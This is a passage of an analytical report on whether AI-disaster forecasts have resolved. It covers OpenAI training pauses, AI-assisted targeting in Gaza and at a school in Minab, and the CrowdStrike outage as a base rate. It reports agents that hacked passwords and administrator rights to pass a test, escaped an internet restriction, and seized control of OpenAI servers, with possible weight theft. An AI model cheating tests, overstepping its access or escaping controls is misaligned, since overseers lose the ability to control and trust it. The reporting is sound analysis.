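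The question should therefore also resolve Yes, more than twenty years early. The researchers measured how much each question's answer would change the estimates of extinction risk made by the study's eight superforecasters. This question ranked fourth of the 13 that the researchers compared with popular ones on forecasting sites.

But the name "power-seeking" makes the result sound worse than it is. The agents gathered passwords and administrator rights to pass a test, and there's no sign that they planned to use that access afterward. The question counts hacking for any purpose, so it can't distinguish an agent cheating on a benchmark from one seeking lasting control.

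### Pauses, a shelved release and stolen weights

OpenAI took several other measures in the following months, but most of them would not count as disabling a system:

- In August it paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A pause in training keeps a model from changing, but people can still run it.
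- In September, after an agent in a training run got past an internet restriction and contacted an outside chatbot, it announced a wider pause. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that this covered training, evaluation and any use of tools by the company's most capable models. A model without tools can't hack anything, so this comes close to disabling it temporarily.
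- It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). This keeps the model from customers, but OpenAI can still run it internally.

The power-seeking question doesn't depend on any of these, because the July shutdown is enough.

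The pauses are more relevant to an older forecasting question, *Will the listed AI companies/labs pause any of their models* (jleibowich and will_aldred, 2023). It asked whether Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind would pause a model before 2025 because the company had detected dangerous capabilities. Fifty-two people forecast on the question, which resolved No for all three companies in January 2025.

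If the question had run until the end of 2026, it would probably have resolved Yes for OpenAI. Some doubt remains because OpenAI shut down the internal model after it had attacked another company, whereas the question seems to be about a developer that finds a danger in testing and stops in time. Anthropic's case is less clear. It announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, which is different from pausing a model.

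In about October 2025, the forecast on a related Metaculus question was a 0.1% chance that any of the three companies would announce a pause in all training runs above a certain size, for safety reasons, before 2026. OpenAI's announcement came in September 2026, too late to count.

Forecasters have also considered whether the agents stole a model by copying OpenAI's weights to an outside computer. Someone could then run the model where OpenAI could not shut it down. On Metaculus' *Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm" in the July*, 14 forecasters gave a 7% chance, as of 9 September 2026, that such a theft would be confirmed. The idea was plausible because on 19 July agents had gained administrator control of a group of OpenAI's own servers and access to some of its stored credentials. OpenAI's account of that intrusion does not mention stolen weights.

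The 7% is lower than the chance of a theft, because the question resolves No if nobody confirms a theft before 2027. If forecasters thought a theft had a 50% chance of being confirmed by then, their estimate would imply a 14% chance that one had happened.

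## Deaths from AI-assisted military targeting

In Gaza and Iran, armies have used AI to help choose targets for strikes that killed large numbers of people. An American strike on a school in Iran killed more than 150 people, exceeding the thresholds in LEAP's question (50 deaths) and in the Metaculus question with the lower threshold (100 deaths). Whether those deaths fulfil a forecast depends on what AI contributed and on the forecast's rules on causation.

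### From data to a strike

Most of these systems advise people rather than fire weapons themselves. Conn (2025) points out in *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems* that an advisory system may not qualify as an "autonomous weapon" because humans are still in charge, yet its use may greatly increase civilian deaths. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) proposes a definition that would include AI involved in targeting, advising or decision-making.

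Targeting with such a system has roughly four steps:

1. Software gathers data, such as phone records, satellite images and intelligence reports.
2. It produces a list of people or places to attack, often in order of priority.
3. People review the list, estimate how many civilians each strike would kill and choose weapons.
4. A commander approves a target, and a crew attacks it.

An error can enter at any step. If the data in the first step are wrong, the software can work as designed and still recommend a school as a target.

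### Lavender and the Gospel

*‘Lavender’*, an article by Yuval Abraham published in +972 Magazine in April 2024, describes Israel's use of such a system in Gaza. Anonymous Israeli intelligence officers told him that the system, also called Lavender, scored almost everyone in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. By their account, it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants, including low-ranking ones, and the army relied on it almost completely in the first weeks of the war.

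According to The Conversation, the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) picks out buildings that militants may be using, and "Where's Daddy?" alerts the army when a person marked by Lavender returns home, often to their family.

The Israeli military has promoted the Gospel openly. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reports that Israeli forces hit more than 22,000 targets in about ten weeks. The military said that AI had selected many of them and that the Gospel helped reduce civilian casualties. Israeli forces hit an average of over 300 targets a day, about three times the 100 a day that an earlier headline in The Conversation attributed to Israel's AI. If both figures are right, the AI did not select most of the targets.

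The officers described very little human review. Early in the war, they could adopt Lavender's lists without checking why it had picked each person or looking at the raw intelligence. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure it was a man (Longreads, 2024). At that speed, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or about five working weeks.

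Before the war, several people discussed each target and a legal adviser approved it, according to Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza*. After Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023, superiors shouted at officers to bring them more targets.

Lavender's reported error rate was about 10%, according to Nover in *Israel’s lethal AI*. If that rate held across the whole list, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. Strikes that killed 3% of them would have caused more than 100 deaths by mistaken identity. Checking that the target was a man would catch only wrongly marked women.

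Even a perfectly accurate list could have led to many civilian deaths. Nordot reports that the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a low-ranking militant and as many as 100 in a strike on a commander. People set those limits, so improving Lavender would not have changed them.

### What the Israeli military denies

*Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (The Guardian, 2024) reproduces the military's full reply. The military denies using any AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether a person is one. It describes Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and says the output is not a list of confirmed militants whom the army may attack. It says that analysts must examine every target independently and that commanders assess the expected civilian harm for each strike. It also denies having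 had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

The military's and the officers' accounts of human review can both be true, because the military mostly describes its rules and the officers describe what they did. But they contradict each other on whether Lavender predicted who was a militant. If it was only a database, deaths from strikes that used it don't belong in a count of deaths caused by AI.

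Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the Israeli military does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. The officers who spoke to +972 had first-hand knowledge and little to gain from describing their own carelessness. But +972 shared their accounts with The Guardian, according to Fortune (2024), so the two publications' reports are not independent. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, concludes that Israel's tools seem to have served speed more than accuracy, but that nobody can fully verify the claims without access to the systems.

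### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles hit Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in the southern town of Minab. In March, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175 deaths. Reports from September give a lower toll of more than 150, including at least 123 children.

The Pentagon has not published its investigation. The fullest account of its findings is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which relies on unnamed officials who took part. The article comes from a Bloomberg investigation that several other outlets have repeated, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

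The school building stood on land that had belonged to a military compound, and US intelligence had classified the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. By 2017 walls separated the school from the base. A satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings. An American analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main intelligence database.

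The old classification then went into the Maven Smart System, targeting software made by Palantir that combines more than 150 sources of data. Preparing a list of proposed targets had once taken hours, but Maven did much of that work in several minutes. The school was one of the recommended targets for the first day, when US forces hit more than 1,000 targets.

Several human decisions made it less likely that anyone would notice the mistake. The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming assault, which shortened the time for checking targets. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian-protection teams by roughly 90%, and the team at Central Command, which carried out the strike, had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the site, though it's unclear whether a review would have saved the school.

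The officials also said some Centcom staff relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies.

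AI therefore did not create the original error. The Decoder identifies the two central failures as the analyst's missed note and the unconnected systems, and both could have happened with paper files. If the officials are right, Maven sped up the process and led some staff to wrongly believe that the software had checked the data.

The role of Anthropic's Claude, which runs inside Maven, is less certain. Air Force Times reports that Claude ranks targets by strategic importance and drafts legal justifications for the strikes. A source close to Anthropic told Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon* that Claude did not draw up target lists. Both accounts could be true, since ranking a list is different from compiling one. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know exactly how the military had used the models, according to The Next Web (2026).

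The evidence is better for Maven's role in the campaign as a whole. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior US officials who said that the Pentagon used Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons.

### Drones in Ukraine

AI also steers weapons directly. Some drones in Ukraine can follow a target by themselves for the last part of a flight, after jamming cuts the pilot's radio link. There appears to be no reliable public count of the people these drones have killed.

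One trader on Manifold cited a New York Times article on Ukraine's AI weapons when betting that people will blame AI for at least 1,000 deaths by the end of 2035. Deaths from weapons that AI controls can count toward that total, but deaths from ordinary drones, which a pilot flies all the way to the target, would not.

If a pilot selects a soldier and the drone kills that soldier, the drone has done what the pilot intended, so the death would not count under the rules about malfunctions or unintended strikes. It could count under a but-for test, because jamming might have stopped an ordinary drone. The number of such deaths could be large, but estimating it would require records of which drones finished their flights without a pilot.

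### Four ways to count the same deaths

The table shows how four rules apply to the strikes in Gaza that used Lavender and to the strike on Minab, assuming the officers' account of Lavender is accurate.

| Rule | Gaza strikes using Lavender | Minab | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus: unexpected AI behaviour, no human negligence | 0 | 0 | Proof of a software fault that careful operators could not have caught |
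| Manifold: one unintended strike that manual direction would have avoided | 0, unless a single mistaken strike killed 100 people | 0 or more than 150 | Whether planners working without Maven would have chosen the school |
| LEAP: an "AI-driven event" that kills at least 50 people | 0, or the toll of any strike large enough to qualify | 0 or more than 150 | Whether "AI-driven" includes AI that advises people |
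| But-for test: deaths that would not have happened without AI | From 0 to thousands | 0 or more than 150 | Records showing what the armies would have attacked without AI |

Metaculus requires an AI malfunction. Lavender's mistakes would not count if the army knew roughly how often it was wrong and used it anyway. Minab is a little harder to judge, because staff thought Maven would flag old data and it didn't. If Palantir had designed it to do that, its failure was a malfunction. But relying on it without checking would probably still be human negligence, so the count would remain zero.

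Manifold's general rule includes incidents that result directly from an AI system's output, although a Tomahawk flying to coordinates that people chose does not match its example of "AI-lead military hardware." The strike killed more than 150 people, enough to meet the rule's threshold. It is debatable whether the strike was unintended, because the crew meant to hit that building but presumably did not know it was a school.

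It is harder for Manifold traders to judge whether the strike would have happened without AI. Planners working by hand would have used the same database, with the same wrong classification. But they would have worked more slowly, so the school might not have been on the first day's list, and someone might have looked at a recent photograph. The Pentagon's investigators are much better placed to judge this.

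For LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute describes the event as "AI-driven" but lists "autonomous or AI-assisted military systems" among the causes that forecasters expected. Minab fits the latter description well, but it is unclear whether it was "AI-driven", since people caused much of what went wrong.

The forecasters probably did not count the Minab strike as a qualifying event. They answered about three months after it, when Maven's part in the campaign was already public, yet the experts' answers implied only about a 16% chance of a qualifying event by 2031. Anyone who thought one had just happened would probably have given a higher figure, unless they saw the war as exceptional. This is only weak evidence of how they read the question, because the officials' claims of over-reliance on AI did not appear until September.

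The but-for test gives the widest range. Nover writes that officers used Lavender to order strikes on "thousands" of targets. If the army could not have identified those people without Lavender, AI was a but-for cause of their deaths and of the deaths of anyone killed with them, which would total thousands even at one death per target.

The Israeli army was under so much pressure to find targets that, without Lavender, it might have bombed other buildings and killed just as many people. A report from Harvard's Belfer Center argues that AI can potentially lower the risk of misidentifying a target, so Lavender could even have reduced the number of deaths. Israel's records of civilian deaths per strike, with and without Lavender, would be the best evidence of its effect.

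### Is the person who approves the strike the cause?

Amodei defended the use of Claude in Iran by saying that "a human makes the final decision". US officials similarly told The New York Times that the Minab bombing was ultimately "human error", whatever the inquiry found about AI, according to Futurism. A strike cannot go ahead without the approval of a person who can refuse and who knows that software makes mistakes. Carlini likewise blames the human reviewer in a question on Manifold.

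However, an event can have more than one but-for cause. If the AI system had not recommended the target, there would have been nothing to approve. Human approval also adds little if the reviewer almost always accepts the system's recommendations. One Israeli officer said he had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

Researchers at the Australian National University warn that automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output without question, could distort decisions about going to war. Psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured this bias in a 1999 experiment in which students monitored instruments in a simple flight simulation. Some students had a computer aid that was usually right. They noticed only 59% of the important events that the aid failed to mention, while students without an aid noticed 97% of them. Many students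 with the aid also followed its wrong advice when fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

The missed events are a good parallel for Minab, where some staff seem to have taken the lack of a warning from Maven as a sign that the data were sound. Following bad advice is closer to what the officers described with Lavender. The laboratory subjects were students rather than trained targeting staff, so it's hard to know whether soldiers would do better because of their training or worse because of the pressure.

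Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn published an experiment in 2024 that used a more military task. About 9,000 adults in nine countries had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, with advice from AI or a human analyst. People who knew a little about AI tended to trust it too much, while those who knew least were slightly more likely to distrust it. The bias levelled off among those who knew most, so training might help.

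Some officers also had a reason to prefer the machine's judgment. One told The Guardian that everyone there had lost people on 7 October, and that "the machine did it coldly", which made it easier. Reviewers probably have reasons besides automation bias for agreeing with an AI system. Their commanders may want more strikes, or agreeing may relieve them of a terrible decision.

Automation bias explains more of what went wrong in Gaza than at Minab. According to the officers, Lavender made the mistakes and people failed to catch them. At Minab, people supplied the wrong information and then failed to catch it, so automation bias explains only the second failure.

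### Responsibility under humanitarian law

Lawyers can assign responsibility for a strike without deciding how much AI contributed. The International Committee of the Red Cross has long argued that duties under humanitarian law belong to people, who cannot transfer them to a machine. In 2021 it called on governments to prohibit autonomous weapons that target human beings. That ban would not cover Lavender or Maven as long as a person approves each strike.

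One of those duties is to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded in September 2026 that the United States had failed to do so at Minab, and that the failure "went beyond negligence". The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks there and in the town of Lamerd, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Its report is not legally binding.

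The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* makes a similar argument about individuals. It says the lack of precautions was so obvious, and the result so foreseeable, that the people who chose the target would struggle to deny having at least consciously accepted the risk. It also cites reporting that the attack did not necessarily involve the Claude-powered part of Maven, but its argument about precautions does not depend on whether it did.

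*Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* warns that civilians may be harmed in ways nobody could have foreseen even when operators act in good faith. Such cases would be harder to prosecute, because a prosecutor would struggle to prove that any operator had intended the harm or knowingly taken the risk. The Global Challenges Foundation (2025) calls the difficulty of assigning responsibility for such harm an "accountability gap".

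Stretching existing law to close this gap could cause new problems. *The International Law Implications of Emerging Terminology for AI* (2025), from the Dutch security research centre HCSS, objects to uses of "command responsibility" that depart from its meaning in international criminal law. The doctrine concerns commanders who fail to prevent or punish crimes by their subordinates. An AI system cannot commit a crime, so it is not a subordinate in that sense.

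A court ruling might be less useful for judging the forecasts than the Pentagon's report, because a court could hold the United States responsible without determining whether planners would have chosen the school even if they had not used AI. In October 2026 Pentagon officials intended to withhold the report at least until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A defence bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to give the report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion, but officials were still describing the investigation as ongoing.

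## The CrowdStrike outage and other large software failures as a yardstick

Software without any AI has already caused disasters as large as those in the forecasts. On 19 July 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed millions of Windows computers, grounded flights and disrupted hospitals and banks. How often such failures happen gives a rough check on the AI forecasts. If they are rare, Metaculus' 80% chance of an AI disaster by the end of 2031 looks reasonable only if AI causes a large share of them or adds many new ones.

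### How one file crashed 8.5 million computers

CrowdStrike's Falcon program monitors a computer for signs of an attack. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, and loads early so that malicious software can't start before it. An error in the kernel can crash the whole machine, while an error in an ordinary program usually closes only that program.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains the failure in detail. CrowdStrike regularly sends Falcon new patterns to look for, and it treats these as configuration data, so it can change them without releasing a new version of the program. The crash developed as follows:

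1. In February 2024 CrowdStrike introduced a new type of pattern. Its definition listed 21 fields, but the code on customers' machines supplied only 20 values.
2. The tests missed the mismatch because every test pattern had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the 21st field. The first patterns that CrowdStrike sent to customers had one too.
3. On 19 July a new pattern required a specific value in that field. CrowdStrike's checking software let it through because it also assumed 21 values.
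4. Falcon looked for the 21st value in a list of 20, read memory beyond the end of the list, and crashed Windows.

A simple check on the length of the list would have prevented the crash, and CrowdStrike added one within a week. The company also had not used a staged rollout, which sends an update to a few machines first and to the rest only if those keep working.

CrowdStrike released a fix within about an hour, but many machines kept crashing at startup and couldn't simply download it. GeekWire describes how staff had to start them in safe mode, which loads only essential software, and delete the faulty file. TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage* notes that staff had to do this on every computer unless they could automate the job. By 29 July, about 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows installations were back online.

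Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) puts the number of affected Windows machines at 8.5 million, less than 1% of the total. The damage was large because so many of CrowdStrike's customers run critical services.

### What the outage cost

The best-known estimate of losses from the CrowdStrike outage is $5.4 billion, from Parametrix, a company that monitors cloud services and sells insurance against outages. It covers the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, excluding Microsoft. The figure comes from a model, because Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) appeared five days after the outage, when few companies could have known their losses.

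Parametrix estimated that the outage disrupted 124 Fortune 500 companies, then modelled their lost revenue and extra expenses. The average loss was $44 million, ranging from $6 million for a manufacturer to $143 million for an airline. Healthcare lost $1.94 billion, finance $1.15 billion and air travel $0.86 billion, according to the Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption*. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike’s Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024) adds that the total leaves out knock-on losses at other businesses, so the full cost was probably higher.

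Delta Air Lines says the outage cost it more than $500 million, which would be nearly 60% of Parametrix's figure for all six airlines. The claim is plausible because Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights in five days while United cancelled about 1,500, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *DOT drops investigation of Delta for CrowdStrike outage* (2026). But most other airlines recovered much faster from the same update, so some of Delta's loss may be due to its own systems. Delta and CrowdStrike have sued each other, and both suits were pending in June 2026.

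Other estimates are much lower. *Unveiling the Global Impact of CrowdStrike Event* (2024), from the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter, cites an estimate by the modelling company Guidewire Cyence that the economic loss was between $1 billion and $3 billion. The bottom of that range is slightly below Metaculus' threshold of $1 billion in 2021 dollars, which was about $1.16 billion by the time of the outage. So the outage might not count, depending on which estimate Metaculus accepted.

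Estimates of the insured loss were smaller still:

| Source | Insured loss | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Parametrix | $540 million to $1.08 billion | 10–20% of its total, based on past studies |
| Guy Carpenter | $300 million to $1 billion | Simulated cyber disasters, adjusted to resemble the outage |
| CyberCube, a risk modelling company | $400 million to $1.5 billion | Its own catastrophe model |
| Property Claim Services | At least $250 million | Survey of the insurance market |

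The last figure comes from Carrier Management (2024). Guy Carpenter counted only business interruption, because nobody had stolen data or demanded a ransom. According to the same article, insurers paid for so little of the damage because policies usually cover an interruption only after 4 to 12 hours, by which time many customers had recovered. Large companies also agree to bear much of any loss themselves, and some policies give little cover for accidents. A year later, Insurance Insider US's *The legacy of CrowdStrike's outage, one year on* reported that people in the industry considered the financial effect on insurers negligible.

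Some claims are still in dispute. United, for example, is suing an insurer that allegedly refused to pay its $5 million share. Insurance Business' *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim* (2026) reports that seven other insurers had paid. If a forecasting question counted only insured losses, the total for the outage could easily be less than $1 billion.

### Other failures of this size

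At least five other failures or attacks since 2017 reached $1 billion or 100 deaths without any known contribution from AI.

| Event | What happened | Toll | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, June 2017 | Russian military malware spread from Ukraine to companies around the world | Over $10 billion, by a White House estimate | Attack |
| Lion Air crash, October 2018 | Flight-control software on a Boeing 737 MAX repeatedly pushed the nose down because of one faulty sensor | 189 deaths | Malfunction |
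| Ethiopian Airlines crash, March 2019 | The same software responded to another bad sensor reading | 157 deaths | Malfunction |
| Change Healthcare, February 2024 | Ransomware shut down a company that handles American medical payments | $3.1 billion | Attack |
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | A faulty update crashed 8.5 million computers | $1–3 billion, or $5.4 billion for the Fortune 500 alone | Malfunction |
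| Jaguar Land Rover, August 2025 | A cyberattack stopped car production for nearly six weeks | $2.55 billion | Attack |

These dollar figures measure different things. The $3.1 billion for Change Healthcare covers only the cost to its owner, UnitedHealth, which spent $2.2 billion responding to the attack and lost $867 million in business, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *The financial toll of the Change Healthcare hack*. It excludes the losses of affected healthcare providers, to whom UnitedHealth lent about $9 billion. Healthcare Dive reports that UnitedHealth first expected a cost of $1.6 billion and raised this to $2.9 billion before arriving at the final figure.

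The Jaguar Land Rover figure is much broader than UnitedHealth's, which covered only the company's own costs. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British nonprofit, combined the carmaker's losses with those of its suppliers and others. Business Today's *Jaguar Land Rover hack triggers £1.9 billion economic loss* (2025) reports that the attack affected more than 5,000 organisations. Rowe's *Jaguar Land Rover cyber loss put at £2 billion* reports that the centre gave a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion and warned that damage to factory equipment or a slow recovery could raise it.

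The Binance theft of October 2026 isn't in the table because investigators haven't determined how much the company's internal AI tool contributed. No other software failure or cyberattack of 2026 appears to have an established cost above $1 billion, though such estimates often take months to settle.

### How often such events happen

Six events occurred in the ten years from 2017 to 2026, a rate of 0.6 a year. The three since 2022 give the same rate. Because there are so few events, the 95% confidence interval for the ten-year rate is wide, from about 0.2 to 1.3 a year.

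The choice of events matters at least as much. The table includes famous cases, and it begins in 2017 partly because of NotPetya. Guy Carpenter lists five medium-sized cyber catastrophes between May 2023 and July 2024, and only CrowdStrike and Change Healthcare are in the table. If the other three also cost $1 billion each, the rate during those months was about four a year. But Guy Carpenter chose them for their importance to insurers, so some may have cost less.

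Thefts are also hard to classify. Hackers whom the FBI linked to North Korea took about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025. A question writer could treat that as economic damage, or as a crime that moved money from one owner to another. Including the Bybit and Binance thefts raises the count since 2022 from three events to five, an average of one a year.

CyberCube gives a lower rate. It estimates from its model that insured losses as large as those from the CrowdStrike outage should occur once every two to six years, or 0.17 to 0.5 times a year. Events costing $1 billion in total should be more common, since insurers cover only a small part of most losses.

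CBS News cites a University of Minnesota preprint that found nearly 21% higher mortality among patients at a hospital hit by ransomware. If the finding is right, attacks on hospitals may have killed many people, but nobody can identify most of the victims, and their deaths don't appear in any table of disasters.

German businesses are also becoming less sure whether anyone has attacked them. The industry association Bitkom asks companies about data theft, espionage and sabotage each year. In 2026 the share that could confirm a successful attack fell from 87% to 67%, and the share that suspected one but couldn't prove it rose from 10% to 29%, according to *German Cyber Attack Losses Now Come With A Range* (Hinton, 2026). Bitkom therefore gave a range for the yearly damage, from €211 billion to €270.8 billion. Even the low figure is far larger than the losses from the events in the table, which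 suggests that most of the damage comes from many smaller attacks.

One event a year is a reasonable rough estimate for attacks, accidents and thefts combined, though the true rate could plausibly be half or double that.

### What share AI would have to cause

Metaculus' 80% forecast dates from October 2025 and covered a little over six years. Assuming a constant rate, it implies about 0.26 qualifying events a year. If one large software event happens each year, AI would have to cause about a quarter of them to match that rate.

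That is the share if AI replaces other causes and the number of disasters stays the same. AI could instead add to the existing disasters, which would make its share of the total smaller.

| Events used for comparison | Yearly rate | AI's share if the total stays the same | AI's share if its events are additional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks, accidents and large thefts | 1 | 26% | 21% |
| All six events in the table of failures | 0.6 | 43% | 30% |
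| Malfunctions only | 0.3 | 87% | 46% |

Malfunctions are the fairest comparison because Metaculus excludes misuse, and attacks like those on Change Healthcare and Jaguar Land Rover would count as misuse. Only the CrowdStrike outage and the two Boeing crashes were malfunctions, and both crashes came from the same design. The 80% forecast therefore implies that large malfunctions will be almost as common in AI until 2031 as they have been in other software since 2017.

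The rule about human negligence makes this standard harder to meet. CrowdStrike's engineers left out a basic check, and Boeing let its software depend on a single sensor. A strict judge could blame people for all three malfunctions, and would presumably do the same if an AI system failed in a similar way.

The rate could still rise above its past level. Companies had few AI systems in important roles for most of those ten years, so AI could cause kinds of accident that don't appear in the table. But a forecaster who says 80% needs a reason to expect a sharp break with the past.

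### Reasons to expect more failures from AI

AI now writes a lot of software. In April 2025 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that well over 30% of the company's new code involved AI suggestions that engineers had accepted, and the share has surely grown since. If AI-written code is about as likely as human code to contain a disastrous bug, AI's share of such bugs should roughly match its share of the code. AI-written code could then easily cause a quarter of all large software failures. AI also lets engineers produce more code, which may leave them less time to review each change.

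There is little evidence that this has led to large outages. Amazon says AI-written code played no part in its run of incidents in March 2026. Nobody appears to have publicly traced a billion-dollar failure in 2025 or 2026 to a bug that AI wrote.

Dependence on a few AI models could make a single mistake much more damaging. The CrowdStrike outage was so large because thousands of organisations relied on the same product. A faulty update to a widely used model could similarly affect its customers all at once. Models could also introduce the same kind of bug at many otherwise unconnected companies.

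Some specialists take this possibility seriously. The insurer Munich Re and CyberCube surveyed 93 cybersecurity experts in 2025, and TechIntelPro reports that LLMs ranked second, behind internet-connected devices, among their near-term worries about failures that affect many companies at once. Atlas Magazine's *Munich Re and CyberCube release report on systemic cyber risks* (2025) adds that the experts would no longer be surprised by an attack on the scale of NotPetya. These are opinions about what could happen, and both companies earn money from insuring or modelling such risks.

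AI systems are also becoming a weak point in companies' security. Help Net Security's *Data breach cost 2026 averaged $4.99 million, AI attacks ran higher* (2026) describes a survey of more than 600 organisations that had a data breach between March 2025 and February 2026. About one in five reported a security incident involving an AI model or application, up from one in eight a year earlier. Of the organisations reporting such an incident, 92% lacked basic access controls on their AI systems.

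In the same survey, IBM (2026) reports that one in four malicious breaches were "AI-enabled", 56% more than the year before. This figure does not directly support the forecast, and it is only coincidentally close to the quarter of events that AI would have to cause at a rate of one a year. The breaches were misuse, the victims themselves judged whether AI had played a part, and many of the attacks might have succeeded without it. They cost $6 million on average, so it would take about 167 of them to reach $1 billion.

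### Reasons to expect fewer

Most precautions against ordinary bugs work just as well against bugs in AI-written code. CrowdStrike now releases new patterns in stages, checks the results before moving on, and lets customers decide when to install them. If it had sent the July 2024 pattern to 1% of the affected computers first, about 85,000 would have crashed, and the loss would have been around $54 million, based on Parametrix's estimate.

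Staged rollouts can't catch every bug. One that appears only on a certain date could reach every customer before anyone noticed. Security companies also have a reason to hurry, because delaying an update leaves customers open to new attacks, as Guy Carpenter points out. It adds that most software suppliers lack CrowdStrike's privileged access to the operating system, so most bad updates can't do as much harm.

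People can also review AI-written code before releasing it, as Amazon now requires for some AI-assisted changes. But human review may not catch every bug. Manual and automated testing missed the CrowdStrike bug for five months.

AI could even reduce the total number of failures by finding bugs that people miss. Help Net Security mentions a model announced in April 2026 that found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Such a model might well have noticed that one part of CrowdStrike's software expected 21 values while another supplied 20. But among the surveyed organisations that had AI agents in their security teams, only 18% used them to find and manage vulnerabilities.

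These precautions make it doubtful that AI's share of disasters will match its share of the code, and so does the possibility that a judge will blame someone else for a bug that AI wrote.

### If AI had written the CrowdStrike bug

No evidence supports a Manifold trader's suggestion that ChatGPT might have written the bug. CrowdStrike says that its engineers created the patterns and that these are separate from Falcon's AI models.

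Eterevsky, who apparently wrote the reply, was reluctant to blame AI for code that a human had reviewed, saying that many people use AI to complete their code but "nobody blames AI for the bugs in their code". But he answered with a clear Yes for accidents in which people fail to check on an AI system.

The two answers are consistent, but together they can make the result depend on a very small difference. Suppose an engineer asked an AI model to write the pattern of 19 July, read it, ran the usual tests and released it. The tests would have passed because they didn't cover the 21st field. By Eterevsky's first answer, the outage would probably not count, although the engineer's review did nothing to prevent it. If the model instead wrote and released the same pattern by itself, and the engineer who should have checked it didn't, the same crash would seem to be a clear Yes on Manifold, though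 Metaculus might still exclude it as human negligence.

The market's rules also require that the incident would not have happened without AI, which could rule out both versions. People had created the mismatch between 21 and 20 values in February. An engineer then triggered the crash by writing a specific value in the last field, and any other engineer who did the same would have triggered it too. To find out whether AI makes such outages more common, researchers would need to compare how often changes written by AI and by people cause failures, rather than rely on a ruling about a single bug.

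Outsiders would also have to learn that AI wrote the faulty line, and often only the company could tell them. As long as companies have a person approve each change, AI could write much of the code behind large outages without any of them causing the Manifold question to resolve Yes.

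## Whether any event reached a forecast threshold

No general question about an AI disaster appears to have resolved Yes by early December 2026. The missile strike on the school in Minab and the theft from Binance were each large enough to pass at least one of the main thresholds, but it is doubtful that AI caused either.

The table shows the size of the largest event in each group of cases as a share of three thresholds, using deaths or dollars, whichever is closer to the threshold. The shares are not adjusted for inflation, which has raised Metaculus' dollar thresholds by roughly a fifth since 2021.

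| Largest event | Deaths | Direct loss | Kind of event | AI as a cause | 100 deaths or $1 billion | 50 deaths or $100 billion | 1,000 deaths or $200 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage: GTG-1002, 2025 | None known | No figure | Misuse | Strong, on Anthropic's account | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Theft: Binance, October 2026 | 0 | About $3.5 billion | Misuse | Weak | 350% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
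| Chatbots: Tumbler Ridge, February 2026 | 8 | No figure | Intended killing by a user | Weak | 8% | 16% | 0.8% |
| Automated driving: Xiaomi crash, March 2025 | 3 | No figure | Possible malfunction | Partial | 3% | 6% | 0.3% |
| Users' agents: deleted content system | 0 | $57,000 | Malfunction | Strong | 0.006% | Under 0.001% | Under 0.001% |
| Developers' agents: Hugging Face, July 2026 | 0 | No figure | Malfunction | Strong | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
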